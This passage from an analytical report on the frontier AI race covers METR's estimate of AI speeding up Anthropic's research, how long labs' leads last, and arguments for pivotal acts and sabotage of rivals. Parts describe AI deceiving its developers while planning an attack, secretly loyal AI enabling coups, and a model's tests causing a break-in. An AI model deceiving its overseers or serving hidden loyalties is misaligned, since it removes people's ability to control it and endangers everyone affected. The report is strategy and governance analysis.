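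The founders of OpenAI had similar worries, according to early emails that became public in 2024 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build very powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, won. A year later the founders were negotiating over who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever objected, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever added that they had set up OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator.

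The emails are good evidence that the founders took the idea of a single winner seriously, but not that they were right. Dario Amodei later applied a more cautious version of the argument to countries in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that a temporary American lead over China might become lasting, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

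The most detailed measurement comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, and said it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

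The 1.9-fold speedup includes progress from every cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

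There are several reasons to treat these numbers as rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. And Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

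Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model, polled informally on Slack, said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls little weight, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor was producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate the gain in researchers' output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold increase (8^0.5). Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is wordy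 or barely useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

But research also needs computing power for experiments, and having AI write the code doesn't supply any. In a formula that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With computing power held fixed, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take researchers who are 3.5 times as productive.

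Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, was 1.88. The company had a reason to estimate high, since it was about to sell shares and faster progress was good news for investors, but also a reason to estimate low, since a doubling would cross a threshold in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July were already past the early-warning threshold. The blogger thezvi pointed out that the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in its share filing that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

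The first step of the argument looks sound, at least for one lab and for tasks that are easy to check. Most of the gain still comes from AI assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that models will soon contribute more on their own.

### How long leads have lasted

A speed-up at one lab widens its lead only if rivals don't get the same speed-up. METR studied only Anthropic, so evidence on whether rivals get the same speed-up has to come from comparing labs.

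GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

The latest lead closed even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that lead equaled about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

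Some of the five points may have been measurement error. Epoch AI gave an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, a score of 161, with a range of 158 to 169.

Labs also finish models some time before they choose to release them, so OpenAI didn't do four months of work in eight days. Anthropic had at least three unreleased models in the second half of 2026, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4. It finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, so Anthropic already had a stronger model when it released Fable 5.2. OpenAI may have had a stronger unreleased model too. Public scores cover only released models, so the lab with the highest score doesn't always have the best model.

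Even so, the public record is hard to reconcile with a quickly growing lead. If Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast for a year while OpenAI continued at 14 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 13 points on OpenAI. No gain like that has appeared in the released models. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's models also speed up OpenAI's research. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced its Mythos models in April 2026, estimated that AI was making engineers about 1.6 times as fast at both companies.

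### What faster progress does to a short lead

People who think only one lab can win reply that these leads come from a period when progress was much slower than it will be. A four-month lead may not have mattered much in 2024, but it could matter a great deal if a lab can make years of progress in four months.

Suppose two labs follow exactly the same path, one about four months behind the other. The follower gets the same help from AI, four months later. The lead in months never changes, but the lead in capability is whatever the leader has achieved in the last four months, so it depends on the pace:

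| Pace of progress | Lead in index points | Time needed to close it at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 5 | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 9 months |
| Ten times as fast | 50 | 3 years 7 months |

A lead could become decisive even if it does not grow in months. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that one project could come to dominate without any sudden jump in capability. The essay series *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats every month of lead as important, including for safety, since a tight race leaves no time for caution.

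There has been one partial test of whether faster progress lets the leading lab pull away. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, but no later lead has matched GPT-4's. But that acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, whose methods rivals could adopt, so it is weaker evidence about a period in which the leader's advantage is a better AI researcher that no other lab has.

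If progress slows, the pattern in the table reverses, and the follower catches up in capability while staying four months behind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that hardware, factories and electricity will limit self-improving AI. METR found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and wasn't confident in the result. A year is also much too short to show whether a lead could be permanent.

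### Building on the leader's model

A fast follower, a lab that stays close by copying or building on what the leader has released, can skip some of the advances the leader had to make. Suppose the leader uses model A to build model B, uses B to build model C, and then sells access to C. A rival can now use C to help build its own next model without having developed A or B. It may even train that model directly on C's answers, which is called distillation. If the lead grows because the leader's models are better at AI research, selling access to C gives rivals the same advantage.

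A rival that uses the leader's model still needs chips, data and a good model of its own to start from, so this works better for another frontier lab than for a start-up. The leader can forbid such use, but it would have to detect violations to enforce the ban.

Rivals can learn from a release without using the model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it built the model. But Arbel and Tokson note that the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

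Some technical leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that is hard to write down, while AI methods spread through papers, product releases and staff who change jobs. This suggests that fast followers have an advantage in AI as long as progress depends mostly on new methods. If progress came to depend more on computing power, a lead in AI would be more like a lead in chipmaking.

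### Keeping the best model inside

The leader's obvious response is to keep its best model, C, for its own research and sell a weaker one. It could also sell C but limit how much work each customer can give it.

To some extent, Anthropic already sells weaker models than the ones it has. It had Model 4 while it was selling a variant of Model 3, and the early version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have weakened the released version to stay below the threshold in its safety framework, a reason unrelated to rivals, but there is no direct evidence for this. Anthropic is more open about protecting its methods. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid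 slowdown calls, research group says*.

Holding back its best model is expensive for a lab, because it needs customers to help pay for its computing power. In a close race, the second-best model it sells instead may be worse than its rival's best, but if the lab is far ahead, that model may still be the best on the market. The strategy therefore costs a lab less when it already has a large lead than when it is trying to get one.

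Secrecy also doesn't protect a model from theft. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies' security is often too weak to keep out hackers backed by a capable state, and a thief who copied the model itself would immediately have the leading lab's AI researcher.

Withholding a better model also hurts people outside the lab. Customers can't use it, and outside researchers can't test it. METR saw Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic invited it to. Rivals may also become less willing to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, where long delays before deployment can end restraint.

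### From a large lead to power over rivals

Even a very large lead in AI gives a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader turns it into military, economic or political power before anyone stops them. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will give a military advantage perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons.

The nuclear comparison doesn't clearly help the argument. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. But it had few bombs at first and didn't use them against the Soviet Union, so it's unclear from this case whether it lacked the power or the will to do so. Today, a country whose rival has much better AI may also have its own nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear weapons aren't connected to networks and would be hard for an AI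 to disable.

A company is in a weaker position than a country because it has no army and may depend on a rival for computing power, as Anthropic does on Google. Its government can also give it orders, such as the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models. A lab might escape these limits if its model became powerful enough, but before then, governments and suppliers could see what was coming and would still have the means to act. A government might also take control of the lab and use the advantage itself, which would make the government, rather than the lab, the single winner.

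### What second place is worth

People who say only one lab can win may mean that one lab will take the whole market, keep a permanent lead, or gain the power to stop everyone else. The prospects of the lab in second place would be very different in each case.

A lab in second place can still earn a lot of revenue. OpenAI was the clear leader until autumn 2025, but Anthropic still reached its 2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Many people in the industry are betting that several labs will succeed. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks want to offer their staff a choice. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger worry. Someone who owns shares in both would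 hope for two winners, but customers who pay to keep several suppliers also make that outcome more likely. The market could still become a monopoly if computing costs rose so high that only one lab could afford them, though regulators can break up monopolies.

A permanent lead would be worth more than a temporary one, but second place would still have value. A lab that always stayed a year behind would have today's best capabilities, including the dangerous ones, in a year. It could sell them to anyone who didn't need the latest model. The race would never end for the leader, because it would have to keep improving its models to stay ahead.

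The claim that the winner takes everything fits only the case where the winner can stop the other labs. Even then, the value of second place depends on how the winner uses that power. Its rivals would be fairly well off if it shared the benefits, which is low enmity in Armstrong's model, but would have almost nothing if it ruled over them.

Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China. They argue that this competition has no finish line, so the only lasting way to win would be to disable the other side permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Likewise, a leading lab would still have rivals unless it chose to use its lead to remove them. Some writers on AI safety call such a move a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from building a dangerous AI.

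## The argument for using a model against rivals and the objections to it

A leading lab could have two different reasons to use its model against its rivals. It might fear that one of them will cause a disaster, or it might want to win. The safety version of the argument goes like this:

1. A rival's unsafe model could harm everyone, however careful the leader is.
2. The rival won't stop, and nobody else will stop it in time.
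3. The leader's own model is safe enough to use, and it could slow or stop the rival.
4. Using it in this way would do less harm than leaving the rival alone.
5. So the leader may use its model against the rival.

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the leader should do so. They often leave premise 4 unstated, but neither conclusion follows without it.

The simpler, commercial version of the argument is that setting back a rival would be profitable whether or not the rival is dangerous. Being first brings a large prize, and the setback makes the leader more likely to win it, by enough to outweigh the cost of causing the setback.

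Unlike a lab that only wanted to win, a lab that cared only about safety would not want to hold back a more careful rival, and it would be happy for a government to stop a dangerous project. Real motives are harder to separate, because a lab that thinks it is the most careful can see any loss for a rival as a gain for safety.

In Armstrong's race model, enmity measures how much less a lab values a rival's safe AI than its own. A lab with no enmity prefers to win only if its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. A lab with an enmity of 0.5 values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, so it would rather win with an AI that is 50% likely to be safe (an expected value of 0.5) than lose to one that is 90% likely to be safe (0.45).

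### From Bostrom's front-runner to the pivotal act

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the book, he thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do this than a human group. One reason is that people avoid large risks. A government would probably not take a gamble that gave it an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed.

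Bostrom (2017) later connected a large lead with safety. For example, the last part of the safety work might take six months and have to wait until the AI is otherwise finished. In a close race, a lab that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one, while a lab that is far ahead has time to do it.

But a safe AI might be less capable than an unsafe one. If it ran a hundred times slower, for example, rivals with unsafe AI would eventually overtake it. The front-runner would therefore have to use its lead to secure enough global coordination to keep unsafe AI from being launched, or at least from winning.

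Bostrom didn't say that a lab should do this by force. A singleton could be a world government that represents many people. He noted that close races make it harder for a small group to take control of the future, but thought that how much this matters depends on a person's values and expectations.

The United States faced a similar choice between force and agreement when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive war during that period, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1946 the US government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

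In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that while only a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act that stops the other projects. Because AI chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, he expected five more projects to be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. If the most powerful projects all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a weak, safe AI would not help either, he argued, because someone else would build a dangerous one a few months later.

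Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also thinks a weaker AI wouldn't be enough, since any AI able to stop every other project is dangerous in itself. In most of the essay, he argues that nobody is on course to build such an AI safely. The essay therefore supports premises 1 and 2 but doesn't give any existing lab a reason to accept premise 3.

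The term "pivotal act" originally covered much more than stopping rivals. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is making people much more intelligent, which needn't harm any other lab.

The definition of a pivotal act also excludes many things a lab might do to a competitor. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, and says that dealing 1% more slowly wouldn't be pivotal. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes how people now use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply was that a delay can count if someone has a plan for using the time. On either view, a lab could justify setting a rival back by a few months as a pivotal act only if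 those months were enough to finish something decisive.

### Critch's objection that the plan itself does harm

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed that AI could cause human extinction and that some unsafe project would probably do so if the world let it continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he denied that the first lab to build safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force.

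He argued that much of the harm would come years before the act. The lab would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. As the lab grew, its staff would stop trusting each other. People who left would tell rival labs about the plan, and those labs would then fear an attack, race harder and take more risks. Once the lab had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before its competitors could defend themselves.

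Critch also thought the argument overlooked an alternative. A lab on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate AI. He agreed that humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down runaway AI, but he didn't think AI labs should plan it. By his account, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to support pivotal acts of this kind in 2022, though he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported them.

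An informal forum post, *Claim*, models the point about racing as a game, though its author warned that the results hadn't been checked carefully. Two equally capable labs each decide whether to race. Racing may cause a catastrophe, which gives both labs a payoff of −1. If it doesn't, the first lab to build a safe AI gets a larger payoff than the other. If neither races, both get 0.

Suppose the first lab gets 1 and the other 0.5. If the winner can immediately shut down the other project, only one AI ever gets the chance to cause a catastrophe. If it can't, suppose that each lab that races adds its own separate risk. The labs then behave as follows:

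| Risk from each AI | Winner can't stop the loser | Winner can stop the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both race, 19% chance of catastrophe | Both race, 10% |
| 30% | One races, 30% | Both race, 30% |
| 60% | Neither races, 0% | Neither races, 0%, or both race, 60% |

At a risk of 10%, both labs would race anyway, so the power to stop the loser makes everyone safer. At 30%, that power brings a second lab into the race and makes nobody safer. At 60%, it can lead to a race that neither lab would otherwise have joined, because each has more to lose by letting the other race alone. The safety argument and Critch's objection can therefore both be right, at different levels of risk.

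### The answers to Critch

The main answer was that regulation is even harder than acting alone. One critic, replying to *Pivotal Act Intentions* on the Alignment Forum, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. The world knew about the danger and had plenty of ideas for regulation, but hadn't banned the research. The critic thought acting alone was far easier, even with the difficulties Critch had listed. Critch replied that the critic had left out the fear and panic that preparing for the act would cause. The critic answered that aiming to act alone still made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after accounting for other labs' reactions.

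A year later, the critic conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI research. Another commenter had already pointed out that the comparison with virus research was weak, because an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, which virus research does not. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models also slightly support Critch, because they show that a government can take a model out of use without help from a rival's AI, although that is much easier than stopping every lab from training one.

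Another answer was that labs already have so many reasons to race that a planned pivotal act would add little. This is plausible for racing in general, since labs already compete for money and staff. But Critch was also concerned about fear. A lab that expects a rival to destroy its hardware has more reason to take desperate risks than one that expects to lose customers.

A third commenter proposed a norm that good people should carry out a pivotal act if they find themselves able to. The commenter argued that bad people would ignore any norm against it, and that good people wouldn't need to race each other because they would be equally happy for any of them to succeed. For this to work, each lab would have to recognise the others as good. Early emails from OpenAI's founders show that they worried about DeepMind winning, and later about one of the founders gaining control.

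Critch developed the alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), suggesting that many companies and governments could each build part of a worldwide system for detecting and shutting down rogue AI. He argued that this would cause less alarm because nobody would be changing the whole world alone. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would have to monitor every computer and force unwilling countries to take part, and that it sounded less frightening only because Critch had left the details vague.

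Yudkowsky was right that sharing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, but it does change who has to agree before anyone uses force. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has since set out a more detailed proposal of this kind, a treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research.

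### What if the leader is wrong about its own model?

Premise 3 requires a lab to judge the safety of its own AI when it has a strong interest in the answer. Suppose the lab correctly estimates that its rival's AI is 60% likely to be safe, but thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe when the true figure is 40%. If it stops a rival that would otherwise have won, the lab raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 60% while believing it has lowered that chance to 20%.

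Labs don't always know what their models are doing. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests only after Hugging Face had contained it. Critch added that an AI asked to plan or carry out an attack might be deceiving the lab, which would make a risky act even less predictable.

The problem gets worse if several labs can act. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to do so. If five labs judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that an attack is justified, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41%.

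The acceptable risk of error depends on what would happen otherwise. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, because he expects everyone to die without it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, as the median AI researcher does in surveys, has far less reason to accept that risk. Premise 1 also depends on an estimate of danger, and a lab may overestimate the danger from its rival as easily as it underestimates the danger it poses itself.

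### Power over rivals is power over others

A lab that can disable dangerous AI projects can also disable safe ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development could let a few people seize power. Forethought, the research organisation behind the report, lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to try, along with heads of state and military officials, in its summary, *AI-enabled coups*. It says such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

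The report identifies three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to leaders.** A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. An AI workforce could be made loyal only to the people at the top.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build an AI that serves them while appearing to serve its users, and others might find this hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have capabilities that nobody else has.

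Using a model to stop rivals would create exclusive access on purpose. Even if the lab's leaders meant well, their successors and anyone who took over the company would inherit the same power.

A defender could reply that the lab would stop only dangerous projects and then hand its power to a legitimate authority. But once the lab had acted, nobody could make it keep that promise. The windfall clause has the same weakness, but here the lab would be promising to give up control as well as money. Some people would still prefer the risk of a dictatorship to the risk of extinction. That judgement depends on how likely each is, and those who stood to rule would be among the people making it.

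### Retaliation and the law

A lab that attacks a rival also has to deal with everyone else who feels threatened. In the discussion Grace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than to let it start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Today's labs have far larger budgets, but they still depend on suppliers and governments that could cut them off.

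One commenter on Critch's post asked what the lab was supposed to do after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. To prevent this, the lab would need an AI that could defeat every army, or would have to become the government itself. Building an AI that could do that safely would be about as hard as building one that was safe in general. Another commenter replied that an act based on persuasion might not provoke governments, but a lab that could persuade the whole world to do what it wanted would raise the objection about power again.

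The legality of acting against a rival depends on what the company does. A company can usually choose its customers and set terms for them, although competition law restricts this more when the company dominates its market. Secretly making a paid service worse could count as deceiving customers. Breaking into a rival's systems is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. Some legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, but generally only when the danger is imminent and there is no lawful way to avoid it.

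The legal test is close to premise 2, so it matters even to people who expect extinction and may not care whether the act is legal. If a lab has good evidence that a rival is about to cause a disaster, it can take that evidence to a regulator or a court. Attacking the rival makes sense only if there is no time for this. One commenter described such a case, in which a rival with an unsafe AI is one day behind. A lab that has planned an attack for years can't easily claim to be in that position.

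### When sabotage pays

The commercial version does not depend on these emergencies, and economists have studied it for decades. Edward Lazear modelled it in 1989 with workers competing for a promotion. Only their ranking counts, so a worker gains as much by lowering a competitor's output as by raising their own by the same amount. A larger pay gap between winner and loser encourages both. Lazear concluded that companies may do better with more equal pay, even though people then work less hard.

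For AI labs, this means that delaying the only rival by a week is as useful as finishing a week earlier. A lab will choose whichever is easier, and a capable model could make either one easier. It also means that making second place more valuable weakens the motive for sabotage. The windfall clause would do this if some of the money went to the losing labs.

Kai Konrad showed in 2000 that sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows, because a contestant who harms one rival also helps all the others, without any effort or risk of their own. Five frontier labs therefore have less reason to attack each other than two would, although several of the race models predict that five would be less careful about safety than two. In a 2003 model by Kong-Pin Chen, the most able contestants attract the most sabotage, so the best one doesn't always win.

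Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch found in 2011 that people competing for prizes in an experiment sabotaged each other more when the difference between the prizes was larger, and less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". A lab's staff might likewise be more willing to degrade the answers its model gives a rival if their managers called it a safety measure, though this is a guess based on an experiment with small sums of money.

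Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found a similar effect in Spanish football after the league began giving three points for a win instead of two. The change was meant to encourage attacking play. Teams did attack more, but they also committed more destructive acts such as fouls, and the number of goals stayed about the same.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that sabotage can be profitable without driving a competitor out of business. Suppose a new requirement adds $2 per unit to a large company's costs and $5 per unit to its smaller competitors' costs, and the market price rises by $4. The large company earns $2 more on each unit it sells. Unlike in a price war, it doesn't have to lose money first in the hope of recovering it later.

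A frontier lab could raise a rival's costs by restricting a model that the rival uses for its own research. But this works only if the rival can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. If a third lab is only a few weeks behind, the rival will switch to that lab's model, and the first lab will lose a customer. The commercial motive is therefore strongest for a lab with a long lead. No lab is publicly known to have had one since GPT-4.

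### What slowing a rival does in the race formula

Armstrong's formula, s = D/e, is a way to weigh the benefit of a larger lead against the hostility an attack would cause. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model one team slowing another, so the following calculation is this report's own. It starts with a lead (D) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, which give a safety level (s) of 0.4.

| What happens | Lead afterwards | Winner's safety if enmity stays at 0.5 | Winner's safety if enmity rises to 1 |
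|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows follower by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Leader slows follower by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follower slows leader by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Follower slows leader by 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower slows leader by 0.4 | 0.2, with places reversed | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the most favourable case for the safety argument, the leader slows the follower by 0.2 and nobody becomes more hostile, so the lead and safety both double. Even the follower's expected payoff rises, from 0.2 to 0.4, because it was going to lose anyway and the winner's AI is now more likely to be safe.

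But if the attack raises enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.4 and the follower's payoff drops to 0. The attack improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. A small attack that causes as much anger as a large one is worse than doing nothing, as the first row shows. If the attack fails but the follower finds out, the lead stays at 0.2 and safety drops to 0.2. The relevant enmity is the follower's, and the follower is the team under attack.

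If the follower slows the leader, the race gets closer and the leader has to cut its precautions. If the teams end up level, neither takes any. The follower can restore the original safety level only by overtaking the leader and building a lead of 0.2, and even then only if the former leader bears no grudge. Chen's model, in which the strongest contestants attract the most sabotage, suggests that attacks would often go in this more dangerous direction.

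Extra competitors also limit how much the leader can gain by slowing a rival. If a third lab is 0.25 behind the leader, slowing the second by 0.2 raises the lead only to 0.25, and safety to 0.5, because the third lab is then the closest rival. To gain more, the leader would have to slow both labs, which would make enemies of both.

The formula leaves out any safety benefit that might come from the passage of time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so slowing that firm could reduce the danger. The calculation also assumes that the leader uses its extra lead for precautions, but a lab with a commercial motive might use it for something else.

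### Threats of sabotage between countries

Governments can make the same argument about each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called their version mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A country that races for dominance threatens its rivals if it succeeds and everyone if it loses control of its AI. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and a country that expects sabotage has a reason not to start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists four possible futures for AI: mutual threats of sabotage, an international halt, a US national project and light regulation.

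Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing because deterrence slows both sides, but warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Countries could then threaten only open military attacks, which would be much more dangerous. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the case for a national race assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states know this. It argues that these assumptions also make the race catastrophically dangerous. A lab would have a further problem with deterrence, which works only if the other side knows about the threat. A company that openly threatened to sabotage its competitors would give its own government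 a reason to stop it.

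## Experiments and simulation games of the race

The mathematical models assume that competitors work out or copy the most successful strategy. Experiments can test whether people placed in a race do this. Simulation games are less controlled, but they let players make treaties, steal secrets and attack each other, which most of the models leave out.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company racing their partner's for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their decisions and on luck.

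In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. The rules were:

- Safe work moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe work moves it 1.5 steps.
- Each round pays a small income. Two safe players get 1 point each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so the average race has nine rounds.
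- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 each.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe work. After a tie, both players face this risk.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe work in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's past moves, positions and accumulated risk throughout.

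### What the rules reward

Suppose first that each player has to pick one kind of work for the whole race. The average payoffs in points are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, unsafe work is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who is sure what the rival will do should do the same. By the test that Askell and colleagues proposed, a player at 60% should choose safe work only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do so too, but at 90% a 3% chance is enough.

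Real players could change their minds during the race, which matters most to someone who has fallen behind. Imagine a race that happens to end after six rounds. One player chose unsafe work in the first round and safe work in the next three, and so has moved 4.5 steps. The other has always been safe and has moved 4. If the leader stays safe for the last two rounds, it will finish at 6.5. The follower's expected payoff is then:

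| Follower's last two rounds | Result | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Loses by half a step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One unsafe | Ties | 56 | 51 | 48 |
| Both unsafe | Wins by half a step | 105 | 87 | 76 |

At every level of risk, the follower is better off switching to unsafe work, because it has almost nothing to lose and two unsafe rounds out of six expose it to only a third of the maximum risk.

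The leader can prevent this by also working unsafely in both rounds. It then still wins by half a step, finishing at 7.5 to the follower's 7. But the leader has been unsafe in half its rounds, so with a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of a setback is 45%, compared with 15% if both had stayed safe. The follower does slightly better by being unsafe even though it loses, because it earns more and only winners suffer setbacks.

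That last rule creates the one situation in which a player should not catch up. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is also unsafe in every round ties and earns 68 points before accounting for the risk. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays half a step behind and loses the race, but keeps an average of 16.6 points without any risk. Staying behind is better when the maximum risk is above about 76%. Real AI labs don't have this protection, because a careless lab in second place can cause an accident as easily as the leader can.

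### What people did

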